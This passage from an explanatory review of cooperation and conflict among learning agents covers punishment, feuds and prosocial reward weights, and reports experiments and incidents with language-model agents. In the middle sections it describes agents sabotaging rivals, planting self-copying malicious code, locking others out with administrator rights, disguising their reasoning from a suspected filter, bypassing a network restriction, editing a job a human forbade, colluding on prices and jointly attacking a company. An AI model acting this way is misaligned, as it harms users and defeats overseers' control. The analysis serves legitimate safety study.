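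The feud ends if A recognises the punishment as a response to its own move. A can protect itself by defecting in rounds 2 and 3, and B will ignore this because B is still punishing. Both then cooperate from round 4. Lerer and Peysakhovich's proof that a partner does better by cooperating with their agent assumes that the partner knows when the agent is punishing. In Coins, copies of their agent earned 63 out of 68 without this knowledge, so punishments must have been mostly rare or short. Their threshold probably helped, because small apparent gains didn't trigger punishment.

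Punishment therefore tends to end when the partner can tell what it did wrong, gains by stopping that behaviour, and can stop without breaking its own rules. The punisher must then recognise the change as cooperation. In the feud over coins, both agents resumed cooperating on schedule, but each did so in a way that the other would punish again.

Stastny and colleagues also prove that the deadlock can be permanent in some repeated games. They construct two agents. Each follows an optimal policy under its own principle but punishes any departure from it forever. After a certain round, neither earns more than the lowest payoff the other can force on it.

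Agents in Adaptive Punishment fine a partner less often when fines fail to change its behaviour. This might be another way for two agents with different principles to eventually stop fining each other, though Tang and colleagues did not test such a pair. An agent would also stop punishing a partner that was exploiting it if the fines had no effect, because the rule depends only on whether the partner's behaviour changes.

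## Conflict between language-model agents

In the small games, agents chose between two moves or could fire a beam, and a numerical reward measured how well they did. A language-model agent has far more possible actions and much vaguer goals. It combines a large language model, a neural network trained to produce text, with software that lets the model run commands, edit files and send messages. A person describes a task in ordinary words, and the agent keeps choosing actions until it finishes or gets stuck.

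### What carries over from the small games

The Q-learners and gradient learners changed their policies as they played. A language model goes through reinforcement learning beforehand, and its weights usually stay fixed while it works. Within an episode, it then adapts only through its context, the text it is working from, which grows as it reads error messages, files and notes from others. The sequence models that Weis and colleagues studied also adapted to their partners through their context.

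The basins and learning rates described in earlier sections therefore apply to training, and only loosely to interactions between two trained agents. A conflict can develop within a single episode, because an agent can read one suspicious log entry and change its whole plan at the next step. The conflict doesn't change the agent's weights, so a fresh copy starts without the suspicion unless it finds the old agent's notes or the developer later trains on records of the episode.

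Training still affects what an agent expects of strangers and how it treats them. Anderson gives an example in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026). Anthropic had trained some of its Claude models to resist adversarial agents. In Vending-Bench Arena, a test in which agents run competing vending-machine businesses, these models lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds. Anthropic attributed this behaviour to that training and to other, business-specific training, and it disappeared when the company left both out for Claude Opus 4.8. Successive models also differ in other ways, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it suggests that training an agent to avoid being exploited can make it more hostile to others.

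The payoff table applies less well to language-model agents, because nobody tells them the values of T, R, P and S. Each agent has to work out from its instructions what it would gain or lose by harming another.

The available moves also differ. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a partner can always retaliate in the next round, and this threat makes cooperation stable. An agent with enough control over a shared computer can take away its rival's ability to act. If the rival can never retaliate, the agent may collect T in every later round instead of P. With the usual payoffs, that is worth 5/(1−γ), which is more than the 3/(1−γ) from mutual cooperation at every discount factor γ, so patience gives the agent no reason to cooperate. The beam in Gathering was a milder version of this move because it removed the rival for only a fixed number of frames.

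Language-model agents can also explain themselves to one another, which the players of the small games could not.

### Three agents and one backend

In its August 2026 experiment, Anthropic started three copies of the same Claude model, each on its own virtual machine (a computer simulated in software). A fourth machine ran a Python backend, the behind-the-scenes part of an application. One agent had to migrate the backend to Rust, another to Go and the third to TypeScript. At first, none of the agents knew about the others. The researchers ran 120 episodes per model and observed each episode for four hours.

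The first clashes required no hostility. When an agent installed its own version, it replaced whatever another agent had installed, at first without knowing that the other agent existed. All the models that Anthropic tested quickly concluded that someone was impeding them on purpose. This was partly right. The other agents were installing their own versions on purpose, but only because they were instructed to.

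The agents then began to protect their own work and sabotage their rivals'. They disabled one another's accounts, repeatedly shut down programs that rivals had started, and planted malicious code disguised as another agent's. Some of this code could copy itself. An Opus 4.6 agent planned to pass off its version of the backend as a rival's, so that the rival would leave it alone. By this stage the agents' suspicions of one another had become self-fulfilling, as in the feuds between Mahadew and Shock's agents.

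Some agents went on to lock the others out of the shared machine, which they could do because the researchers had given them administrator rights. A Mythos Preview agent considered a lockout and weighed the possible harm to "real colleagues" against an endless fight that would leave the system unusable.

A simplified version with two agents shows why such a fight is hard to leave. Suppose an agent gets 1 if its own language is in place at the end and 0 otherwise. If both agents stop and ask a person to choose, each has an even chance of getting 1. If both persist, neither version lasts, and each agent loses c, the penalty it assigns to a broken backend.

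| | Rival stops | Rival persists |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent stops** | ½, ½ | 0, 1 |
| **Agent persists** | 1, 0 | −c, −c |

An agent that cares only about its literal instructions has c = 0. Persisting earns it 1 instead of ½ if the rival stops, and 0 either way if the rival persists, so it never has a reason to stop. When c is above 0, the payoffs are in the same order as in Chicken. The agent then does better to stop if the chance that its rival will persist is above

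1/(1+2c).

The threshold is one third at c = 1 and one ninth at c = 4, so an agent that cares more about the shared system gives way sooner. But a lockout also ends the fight and gives the agent its full payoff of 1. Concern for the backend can therefore become a reason to use force, as it did in the Mythos Preview agent's reasoning.

### How the episodes ended

Anthropic sorted the episodes into four outcomes.

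| Outcome | What happened |
|---|---|
| Force | One agent ended the conflict by locking the others out |
| Passivity | All but one agent refused to take further part |
| Truce | All the agents agreed to a settlement, by standing down or in some other way |
| Unsettled | The agents had not resolved the conflict after four hours |

Most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the oldest models in the comparison, ended by force or never settled, and dozens were still unresolved after four hours. Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 settled most of their episodes within two hours. Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its episodes (about 118 of 120).

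In many of the truces, the agents first recognised that the others had conflicting instructions and were not simply hostile. They apologised in shared files or in the notes attached to their code changes. They removed their malicious code, explained the conflict and asked for a human to step in. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote that its peers had behaved with integrity and that it had behaved badly. A player using contrite tit-for-tat makes amends by accepting retaliation for an accidental defection, whereas this agent admitted to a deliberate attack.

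Agents can use such messages to tell a partner what a change in behaviour means, which the feuding agents with fixed punishment periods had no way to do. The other agents can also check whether the malicious code is gone, so they don't have to rely on the apology alone.

Some truces with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 came only after one agent had locked out the other two. That agent then reversed the lockout, and all three agreed to a settlement. Narrow self-interest doesn't explain the reversal, because an agent that cared only about completing its migration would have had no reason to let the others back in. The lockout may have removed the immediate threat and given the agent time to find out what the others had been trying to do, or the agent may have had second thoughts about the harm. Anthropic's description doesn't establish which explanation is right.

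These episodes also show that the 98% figure measures how conflicts ended, not how peaceful they were. An agent could attack its rivals, shut them out, then restore their access and apologise, and the episode would still count as a truce.

The agents reached a truce in 118 of 120 episodes, which puts the truce rate between roughly 94% and 99.5% when only sampling error is counted. The setting adds more uncertainty than the sample size. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), a commentary on the experiment, notes that the researchers created the conflict and also gave the agents administrator rights, two conditions that seldom occur together in ordinary use. The results therefore can't be used to estimate how often such conflicts would begin. Anthropic tested only its own models, always in groups of identical copies, and published the work as a blog post without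 the code.

### What the users lost

In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents settled the dispute with a contest. Each wrote its own version of the backend, and they compared the versions' performance. In the example Anthropic describes, the Go and TypeScript agents accepted defeat and let the Rust agent take over the code. This ended the conflict, but two of the three users would not have got what they asked for.

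The backend could end up in only one language, so some loss was unavoidable. But a person who learned of the conflict could have picked a language, set up separate copies or kept the Python version. Agents that called a truce and asked for a human left those options open. In the contest, the agents made the choice themselves and treated their agreement as binding.

The agent working on Rust proposed the contest because Rust would probably win, and described the idea in its reasoning as self-serving but principled. It looked for measures that the others would think were fair, and reminded itself not to seem to be choosing them for its own benefit. As in Stastny and colleagues' coin game, an agent that accepts any reasonable standard gives an advantage to a partner that picks the one most favourable to itself.

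*The Agents Called a Truce* recommends controls that the agents cannot renegotiate. A coordinator with real authority could have chosen one language before work began, and agents without administrator rights could not have locked one another out. It also recommends a rule that stops work and returns the decision to a person when instructions conflict.

In another Anthropic experiment, groups of 10 to 80 agents spent 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game. In some groups, the prompt named one agent as chief executive and told the rest to take assignments from it. This made little difference, which the commentary attributes to the chief executive having no power to cancel work or control budgets.

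Agents can also avoid conflict by working in separate files. In the game-building groups, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents completed most of the changes they proposed, mainly because they hardly touched one another's files. Only Sonnet 5 agents shared files extensively and still completed most of their changes. In groups of 80, Sonnet 4.6 agents proposed 876 changes and Opus 4.6 agents proposed 980, but both completed few of them. Keeping to separate files works when a project can be divided, but the three agents migrating the backend were all working on the same one.

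### Whether considering others' goals explains the truces

Anthropic suspects that successful agents consider what other agents want and how they will react, and have the judgement to stop and defer to a human when a task becomes ambiguous. On this account, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 kept escalating because they repeatedly failed to consider the other agents' goals.

The truces fit this explanation, since many began when an agent recognised that its rivals were also following instructions. A separate test offers some indirect support, because Mythos 5, the model that reached the most truces, was also the best at using what its partners knew. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a decision in which the evidence all four had pointed to the wrong option, while facts known only to individual members pointed to the right one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly in about 85% of 400 episodes,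 compared with 17–36% for the other models. A single agent that had all the facts was almost always right.

But this is only a pattern across models that differ in general ability and training as well as in how they reason about others, and any of these differences could explain the results. It is also unclear whether agents stop fighting because they have understood their rivals, or try to understand them because they have already decided to stop fighting. A more direct test would use one model throughout and prompt only some of its agents to work out what the others want before acting. Anthropic's experiment did not vary whether agents were prompted to do this.

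The sabotage is also hard to explain if the models were generally unable to take another's perspective. To disguise a program, an agent has to anticipate what its rival will look for and what the rival will conclude. The Opus 4.6 agent did this when it planned to pass off its work as a rival's, although Anthropic names Opus 4.6 as one of the two models that failed to consider others. The Rust agent likewise worked out which tests its rivals would accept and used this to its own advantage. An agent can predict a rival's behaviour without caring what happens to it, so the older models may have lacked concern for their rivals more than the ability to predict them.

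General ability doesn't seem to be enough either. Anthropic notes that the Mythos models often locked the others out before settling the conflict productively. An agent that carries out plans better can also use force sooner.

Another possible explanation is that newer models behave better when they suspect a test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 reports that the model is somewhat more likely than many recent Claude models to consider that it may be in a test. When the researchers tried to suppress this awareness by altering the model's internal activity, its behaviour did not change dramatically. This result makes the explanation less likely, but the researchers tested other scenarios.

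### Repeated games between identical models

Anthropic also had Claude agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma and let them communicate. The agents settled on the same strategy and all defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards. The company reports no scores, so the size of the loss is unclear.

This does not have to be a feud. Copies of one model with similar instructions tend to reason alike, and each may decide to exploit the other in the same round. Suppose two agents each defect in a fraction d of rounds. If their choices are independent, each earns on average

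3 − d − d².

If both agents always defect in the same rounds, each earns an average of 3 − 2d. At d = 0.2, that is 2.60, compared with 2.76 if they defect independently. The average is lower because neither agent ever defects while the other cooperates, so neither ever receives 5.

Acting alike could also make it easy for identical agents to switch to cooperation at the same time, which independent Q-learners seldom manage. If an agent were certain that its copy would make the same choice, it would be choosing between a payoff of 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, so it would cooperate.

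Whether a model reasons this way depends partly on its approach to decision theory. Under causal decision theory, an agent considers only what its choice will cause, so it defects in a single round even against a copy. In Newcomb-like problems, where the outcome depends on a prediction of the agent's choice, Mythos 5's answers agree with this theory less often than those of earlier Claude models. This tendency might make peace among copies easier, though Anthropic doesn't link it to the truces. It would do less to prevent conflict with a different model, whose choices may have little to do with the agent's own.

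Claude agents have cooperated successfully in another repeated game. Anthropic placed three to eight of them in a market where all sold the same product and paid the same wholesale price, and instructed each to maximise its own profit. Undercutting was equivalent to defection, because it could win a seller customers but would eliminate profits if everyone did it. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost at once and agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without any direct communication, they still matched prices to the penny by reading the public listings.

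The sellers avoided a price war at the expense of their customers. The contrast with the prisoner's dilemma suggests that communication alone doesn't determine the outcome, since agents that could talk defected together and agents that could not talk colluded. The public price list may have helped the sellers collude by giving them an obvious price to match.

Agents can also harm one another without suspecting each other or regarding each other as enemies. In a further experiment, Claude agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They soon flooded it with automated requests, 30 times a second. In one run, the system accepted only 117 of 2.4 million requests. Each agent's requests reduced the others' chances, much as in a many-player game where everyone defects. A rule limiting requests would address this problem more directly than empathy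 would.

### Simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) put leading language models into simulated nuclear crises to observe decisions that earlier work had only theorised about. He reports that the models reasoned in sophisticated ways. As the previous experiment showed, such reasoning can serve an attack as well as a settlement, so it doesn't by itself indicate restraint. These simulations also only approximate the pressures of a real crisis.

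In earlier work, from 2021, Payne argued that AI systems lack the bodily and emotional basis that shapes human judgement about war, "for better and for worse". An agent without emotions would have no anger to drive retaliation, but also no distress at another's suffering to hold it back. The turf war shows that an agent can retaliate without anger, by reasoning about how to protect its task.

Payne also cites survey experiments with people, which suggest that a nuclear threat may be more credible if an automated system would carry it out, because humans would have less control. Grim trigger relies on the same kind of commitment, and an accident can set it off as easily as an attack can. Johnson (2023), whose work Payne also discusses, argued that faster decisions and opaque machine reasoning could undermine the careful signals on which nuclear stability depends. In a feud, those signals would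 let one side show that its move was a mistake.

### Conflicts that nobody staged

Anthropic has also documented an unintended conflict between agents over a shared workspace. The company monitors most internal use of its models, including ordinary work and evaluations. Its June 2026 account of this monitoring describes several Mythos 5 agents that were solving mathematics problems. A faulty setup sometimes started them in the same working directory, where they shared files, tools and a request limit.

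Many of the agents shut down other agents' processes and tried to protect their own. They disguised their processes, created decoys and ran background programs to remove duplicates. They competed for resources, as the agents in Gathering did when apples were scarce. Unlike the agents migrating the backend, they had compatible goals, since one agent could solve its problem without preventing another from solving its own.

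Some of them also wrongly concluded that an automatic filter was scanning their reasoning for certain keywords and shutting them down, so they began to disguise their wording. This error differed from mistaking an accident for an attack, because these agents were defending themselves against an opponent that did not exist. The disguised wording also affected people outside the conflict, since it makes an agent's reasoning harder for its overseers to check.

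Anthropic calls such conflicts very rare and found only this one in the traffic it monitored. One case is too few to estimate how often they would occur when companies run many agents in shared workspaces. Behaviour in real use inspired the August experiment, but Anthropic does not identify the source, so it is unclear whether the two reports concern the same event.

Agents seem to get around an obstacle more often than they attack whoever put it there. The same monitoring found Mythos 5 circumventing restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of its responses. In one case, the model got past a network restriction that blocked some content, and noted in its reasoning that this could count as evading security controls. In another, an agent working under a supervising agent cited the supervisor's instruction as permission to edit a running job, although both had acknowledged that a human had told them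 not to touch it. Anthropic reports no attempt by these agents to punish the people whose rules they broke.

An agent can also harm a person by complying too readily. *Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, describes a live study from February 2026 in which twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make agents fail. Four of the agents ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. The agents had email accounts, a shared chat server and broad control over their own machines.

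One researcher asked another person's agent, Ash, to keep a fictional password secret. She then asked it to delete the email that contained the password. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, and after she kept pressing, it suggested resetting the whole email account. She approved, and Ash checked with her once more before going ahead. The reset cut off Ash's access to its mail, so its owner bore the consequences of someone else's request.

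Ash had given a stranger's wishes too much weight, although an observer who saw only the disabled account might suspect sabotage. Making Ash more accommodating could have made the problem worse. The study shows that such failures are possible, but not how common they are, because the researchers were looking for weaknesses and let several people use the same agent, against the security advice for the agents' software.

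Agents can also cooperate too readily with one another. Anderson discusses a July 2026 incident in which a group of OpenAI agents found unintended ways to communicate and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One agent reasoned that it should continue the attack because its peers were doing so. OpenAI believes the agents deferred to one another partly because it had trained them to work under a coordinating agent. Anderson warns that strong deference makes large-scale collusion more likely. He expects competitive training to carry the opposite risk, because agents that learn to resist exploitation may also become harder to divert from their goals, even when a person wants them to stop.

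## Giving the partner's payoff weight in the agent's own objective

Empathic concern changes the agent's own objective, whereas punishment gives its partner a reason to stop defecting. The objective gives weight λ to the partner's payoff and 1−λ to the agent's own. At λ = 0.5, a point for the partner counts as much as a point for the agent, and at λ = 0.4 it counts two thirds as much (0.4/0.6).

The idea comes from social psychology, where "social value orientation" refers to the weights a person gives to their own and others' outcomes. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) builds the same kind of weighted sum into the rewards of learning agents. To compute this sum, an agent must know or estimate its partner's payoff. The calculations below assume that it knows.

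### Two thresholds

Suppose the agent expects its partner to cooperate. If it cooperates too, both get R, so the weighted value is also R. If it defects, it gets T and its partner gets S, which is worth (1−λ)T + λS. Cooperating is at least as good when

λ ≥ (T−R)/(T−S).

Now suppose it expects its partner to defect. Cooperating is worth (1−λ)S + λT and defecting is worth P, so cooperating is at least as good when

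λ ≥ (P−S)/(T−S).

The numerators, greed and fear, are what the agent gives up by cooperating. Each denominator adds the partner's gain to that loss. At the standard payoffs, an agent that cooperates with a cooperator loses 2 and its partner gains 3, so the greed threshold is 2/5 = 0.4. An agent that cooperates with a defector loses 1 and its partner gains 4, so the fear threshold is 1/5 = 0.2. If the weight on the partner's payoff is above 0.4, the agent cooperates whatever its partner does. These figures are calculated from the payoff table, not measured in experiments.

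*Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025) reaches an equivalent condition from biology. Its agents carry short strings of "genes", and each adds its partner's reward, multiplied by the fraction of genes they share, h, to its own. Two agents that match on three genes out of four have h = 0.75. If cooperating lowers an agent's own reward by c and raises its partner's by b, these agents favour cooperation when c < hb. Here h corresponds to λ/(1−λ), so the condition is equivalent to λ > c/(b+c).

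### What a moderate weight does

To cooperate, an agent that is unsure what its partner will do needs a weight between the two thresholds. If it thinks its partner will cooperate with probability q, the standard payoffs require λ ≥ (1+q)/5. The weight adds 5λ to the slope of −(1+q) that pulled the naive learner without memory towards defection. When both learners have weights above 0.4, the slope is always positive and they reach full cooperation from any starting point.

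Which incentive is larger determines what happens between the thresholds. The table compares the standard payoffs with another prisoner's dilemma, in which T = 4, R = 3, P = 2 and S = 0. In this second game, the greed threshold is 0.25 and the fear threshold is 0.5. Each entry is the weighted value of an outcome to the agent, again calculated by arithmetic alone.

| Outcome | Standard payoffs, λ = 0.3 | T=4, R=3, P=2, S=0, λ = 0.4 |
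|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | 3 |
| Agent defects on a cooperator | 3.5 | 2.4 |
| Agent cooperates with a defector | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Both defect | 1 | 2 |

With the standard payoffs, the agent now faces a game of Chicken, in which it would cooperate with a defector but still defect against a cooperator. Mutual defection is no longer an equilibrium, but neither is mutual cooperation. If two naive learners both have λ = 0.3, the slope for each is 0.5 − q, so any difference between them grows. As one cooperates less, its partner learns to cooperate more, which leads the first to cooperate even less. Eventually one always cooperates and the other always defects, for payoffs of 0 and 5, although both give the other's payoff the same weight.

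The other payoffs turn the game into a stag hunt. An agent with λ = 0.4 gets 2 by matching a defector and only 1.6 by cooperating, so mutual defection remains an equilibrium alongside mutual cooperation. Naive learners end up in mutual defection whenever their starting probabilities of cooperating add up to less than 0.8. This happens for 32% of starting pairs, whereas selfish learners would end up there from all of them. Moderate concern therefore makes the hostile outcome less likely in this game but doesn't eliminate it.

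*How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls T−R the chicken-type part of a dilemma and P−S the stag-hunt-type part, and the two columns fit those names. A moderate weight on the partner's payoff cancels the smaller incentive but not the larger one.

In the stag-hunt case, though, an agent with λ = 0.4 cooperates with partners it expects to cooperate and defects against those it expects to defect, so a constant defector can't exploit it for long. No fixed weight achieves this at the standard payoffs. Between 0.2 and 0.4, the agent cooperates with partners it expects to defect and defects against those it expects to cooperate, and above 0.4 it cooperates with everyone.

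Concern also affects what an agent can credibly threaten. Selfish players need a discount factor γ of at least 0.5 for grim trigger to sustain cooperation. If both have λ = 0.1, a successful betrayal is worth 4.5 instead of 5, and the minimum γ falls to about 0.43. At λ = 0.2 it falls to a third. Above λ = 0.2 the threat is no longer credible, because an agent in mutual defection would rather cooperate, even unilaterally, than keep punishing. Two agents with weights above 0.4 cooperate with each other without a threat, but neither could credibly threaten to punish a selfish partner for defecting.

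### One prosocial learner in a stag hunt

A designer often controls only one of the agents in a game. Peysakhovich and Lerer, who built the switching agent, studied this case in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* (2017). They used the same weighted objective and called an agent with a positive weight prosocial. They proved that in a stag hunt, raising either player's weight enlarges the set of starting points from which learning leads to mutual cooperation. If one player's weight is high enough, that set includes almost every starting point, even when the other player is selfish.

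The proof asks how confident an agent must be in its partner before it cooperates. In the notation used here, the minimum probability is

[(P−S) − λ(T−S)] / (R−T+P−S).

In the stag hunt with R = 4, T = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, the confidence an agent needs in its partner's cooperation before it cooperates is (1−3λ)/2. A selfish agent needs 50% confidence, and an agent with λ = 0.2 needs 20%. From λ = 1/3, the agent cooperates however little it trusts its partner. A selfish partner then learns to cooperate too, because cooperating earns it 4 and defecting earns it 3. If the pair would otherwise have settled on mutual defection, the prosocial agent's own payoff rises from 1 to 4. In a prisoner's dilemma, the same partner would learn to defect and receive T.

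Peysakhovich and Lerer then trained agents on a stag hunt in which joint hunting gave a payoff of 2, foraging gave 1 and hunting alone brought a loss that they varied. The agents were either selfish or prosocial, with λ = 0.5. One prosocial agent in a pair helped almost as much as two, but neither arrangement guaranteed joint hunting. This may be because, under the formula, a weight of 0.5 with these payoffs halves the confidence an agent needs in its partner before it will hunt, but never reduces it to zero.

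The benefit was less dependable in groups of five. When four agents each played only with a fifth in the centre, making the central agent prosocial greatly increased the chance that everyone would hunt. When all five played one another, a single prosocial agent had little influence. In another game, where the group's result depended on its least hard-working member, coordination stayed poor even when all five were prosocial.

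The researchers also built grid games with similar incentives. In one, an agent could pick a young plant for 1 point or wait until it matured, when picking it gave both players 2 points. Having one prosocial agent helped in this game, because its partner easily learned to wait once that agent did. In another game, a stag chased the nearest agent and injured anyone it met alone. Random exploration rarely brought both agents to the stag at once, so even a prosocial agent learned to keep away, and having only one prosocial agent in the pair made little difference. Giving weight to the partner's payoff makes a good joint outcome more valuable to an agent, but the agent still has to reach that outcome during training to learn its value.

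### Two concerned agents in the prisoner's dilemma

The main recent test comes from Albarracin and colleagues, in the August 2026 revision of their study. Their agents predict what the partner will do, calculate the weighted value of each move and then choose with some randomness. The larger the advantage of cooperating, the more likely they are to cooperate. At the standard payoffs, the probability is

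1 / (1 + e^(−β[5λ − (1+q)])),

where q is the predicted chance that the partner will cooperate and β, the precision, sets how closely the agent follows the values. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and at very high β it always takes the better move.

The next table shows how often both agents cooperated when they had the same weight. The last column is a rough calculation from the formula, not part of the study. It assumes that β is 4, a value the team used in one of its analyses, and that each agent correctly predicts how often its partner cooperates.

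| λ of both agents | Mutual cooperation | Calculated |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 19.5% | 25% |
| 0.4 | 53.0% | 55% |
| 0.5 | 82.9% | 83% |
| 0.7 | 99.1% | 99.5% |

The calculation comes close, which suggests that the payoffs, the weight and the randomness of choice account for most of the result. It also explains why cooperation rises gradually instead of jumping at 0.4. An agent with that weight barely prefers cooperation when it expects its partner to cooperate, so it often defects by chance. At 0.5, chance defections still spoil about one round in six for the pair. The shortfall at 0.3 may arise because a game of Chicken pulls the agents towards opposite moves.

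Pairs with high weights recovered quickly from isolated defections, while pairs with low weights stayed in mutual defection. The formula explains the recovery more simply than the comparison Albarracin and colleagues draw to apology and forgiveness. At λ = 0.7, concern adds 3.5 to the case for cooperating, and the case for defecting never exceeds 2, so the agent favours cooperation whatever it expects next. It doesn't need to decide whether a defection was deliberate, and so avoids the spiral of suspicion that trapped Mahadew and Shock's intent-inferring agents. At λ = 0.1, concern adds only 0.5, against at least 1 for defecting. Such an agent would defect even if nothing had gone wrong, so an accidental defection does not explain its failure to recover.

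### Prediction and planning without concern

Pairs that modelled their partners in the same way but had λ = 0 hardly ever cooperated, however much they learned about each other. In the formula, defection is the better move for every value of q when λ = 0, so no prediction can change the choice.

Learning about a partner made a modest difference when the partner was cooperative and the agent's weight on the partner's payoff was close to the point where cooperation begins. The thresholds don't predict this, since at the standard payoffs an agent needs a higher weight to cooperate with a partner it trusts. These agents also value moves that reveal something about their partner, which might explain the gain, but Albarracin and colleagues have not isolated that effect.

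In a simplified version, each agent used a fixed model that treated its partner as selfish. With λ = 0.3, both agents cooperated in 78% of rounds, compared with 19.5% in the main experiment. The team cautions against comparing the two rates directly, but the increase is consistent with the payoff arithmetic. An agent that expects its partner to defect needs a weight of only 0.2 to cooperate, so two agents that wrongly expected each other to defect cooperated more often.

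The simplified version also tested how far ahead agents should plan. The last row of the table below uses a prisoner's dilemma with less temptation to defect (T = 4, R = 3, P = 2, S = 1).

| Payoffs | λ | Plans 1 round | Plans 4 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.3 | 78% | 56% |
| Standard | 0.5 | 100% | 83% |
| Standard | 0.7 | 100% | 92% |
| Less temptation | 0.3 | 17% | 20% |

The researchers interpret this as planning that amplifies whatever preference the payoffs and the weight create, but the numbers fit at least as well with longer plans making the agents' choices more random. The planner scores each plan by its average value over all the rounds it considers, so the immediate move counts for less as the plan gets longer. Two agents that chose at random would both cooperate in 25% of rounds, and every row in the table moves towards that figure.

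With the full model of the partner, planning further ahead had no discernible effect in pairs with weights of 0.5 or 0.7, and it slightly reduced cooperation at 0.3. Against tit-for-tat, planning further ahead strongly increased cooperation and the agent's payoff, even at a weight of 0.3. The agent could predict that its partner would return each cooperative move, so it had a selfish reason to cooperate in addition to its concern for the partner.

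### Shared rewards and larger groups

A self-interested agent may have no reason to accept a weight that lowers its own payoff. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, raise this objection to methods that build in prosocial rewards. They propose that agents agree in advance to give each other a fixed share of their rewards. If each of two players keeps a share 1−λ and gives the other λ, the reward each actually receives equals the weighted objective from the start of this discussion.

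The researchers look for the largest share of their own rewards that agents can keep while cooperation is still the better choice whatever the others do. For the standard prisoner's dilemma, the greed threshold of 0.4 means that this share is 60%. The exchange also limits the damage when one player defects on a cooperator, because the defector ends up with 3 and the cooperator with 2, instead of 5 and 0. If the cooperator's concern for its partner existed only in its objective, it would still receive nothing. But selfish players need some way to enforce the exchange, and the proposal doesn't specify one.

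Players in larger groups may have to share more of their reward. Tang and colleagues used a five-player public goods game in which the pot triples, and there each player must keep less than 60% of its reward for full contribution to be worthwhile. With ten players and the same tripling, the limit falls to 30%, because each contributor gets back less of each unit it puts in. In other group games, the share players must give away doesn't grow with the group if agents can direct their transfers to particular players.

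*Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) tested the exchange on neural-network agents in three games with five or seven players. In one game, agents picked apples, which grew back more slowly as a patch emptied and not at all once it was bare. Groups of two to four selfish agents kept the patches alive, while groups of five to seven stripped them. In another game, agents had to clean a river before apples would grow. In the third, they could eat mushrooms that benefited either the eater or the other agents.

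The team first trained the agents on their own rewards alone, then gradually increased the share of reward they exchanged as training continued, so the agents had to unlearn selfish habits. In one of the seven-player games, the group's total reward averaged 208 when agents kept 46% of their own reward, 295 when they kept 33% and 540 when they kept 29%. Sharing more brought no further improvement. At 29%, each agent's objective gave its own reward two and a half times the weight of any other agent's.

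Leibo and colleagues had left open whether agents could stop harmful behavior they had already learned if conditions changed. These results suggest that they can if every agent's rewards change and training continues. However, the results come from five runs per setting, and selfish agents in these games did harm mainly by overusing or neglecting a shared resource. Agents that have learned to disable one another might find it harder to stop, because the first to stop may be attacked before the others adjust.

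### Spite as a negative weight

The same objective can represent hostility. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) places agents on a scale where 0 means being indifferent to others, 1 means valuing their welfare equally with one's own, and negative numbers mean being adversarial. An agent with a negative weight counts its partner's loss as its own gain, which is a simple definition of spite.

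In a prisoner's dilemma, spite is hard to detect because selfish agents defect too. It is easier to detect in a stag hunt. With R = 4, T = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, the greed threshold is −1/3. An agent whose λ is below that will defect on a cooperator, giving up 1 point to reduce its partner's payoff by 4. Gain can't explain this because the agent earns less, and protection and punishment can't because it would do the same to a partner that was certain to cooperate forever.

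Some punishing agents, such as the switching agent of Morri and colleagues, become spiteful for a limited time. If an agent is permanently spiteful, its partner's making amends does not give it a reason to stop.

If both agents have a weight of −1 on the scale above, the game becomes zero-sum, so whatever one gains in its own objective, the other loses. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are then worth the same to both of them. Since no peaceful outcome is better for both than conflict, better communication or more accurate inference would not give them a reason to settle.

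### What unreturned concern costs

Albarracin and colleagues also played an agent with λ = 0.6 against fixed strategies, for 100 rounds in each of ten runs. It cooperated in 97–100% of rounds whatever its partner did. This worked well with tit-for-tat, where both averaged 2.98 points per round. Against a partner that always defected, the agent averaged 0 and its partner 5.

The agent predicted that its partner would defect and cooperated anyway. Its forecasts of the defector's moves had a Brier score of 0.001. This score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and what happened, so 0 is perfect. The agent did almost as badly with a partner of the same design with λ = 0, falling 4.9 points behind in each round.

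The agent acted consistently with its own objective, which values being exploited at 0.6 × 5 = 3, the same as mutual cooperation and three times as much as mutual defection. With a weight above 0.6 on its partner's payoff, the agent would prefer being exploited to mutual cooperation, even though the pair would earn a total of 5 points instead of 6.

Peysakhovich and Lerer mostly considered weights up to 0.5 for this reason. Within that limit, an agent gives up some of its own payoff only if the pair's total rises. But the limit does not prevent exploitation. Cooperating with a defector produces a total of 5, compared with 2 for mutual defection, so an agent with λ = 0.5 still accepts the loss, even if it is the one that loses every time.

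An agent that gives weight to its partner's payoff however the partner behaves can also make that partner more hostile, because a selfish learner learns to defect on it. This happened to the unconditional cooperator that Morri and colleagues trained. Peysakhovich and Lerer's prosocial agent avoided it only because it played a stag hunt, where a partner has no reason to defect on a cooperator.

Albarracin and colleagues set λ by hand and kept it fixed throughout each game. The game has only two moves, and the paired agents share the same basic design. Each agent can estimate its partner's λ but does not use that estimate to adjust its own.

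## Working out what the partner wants and feels

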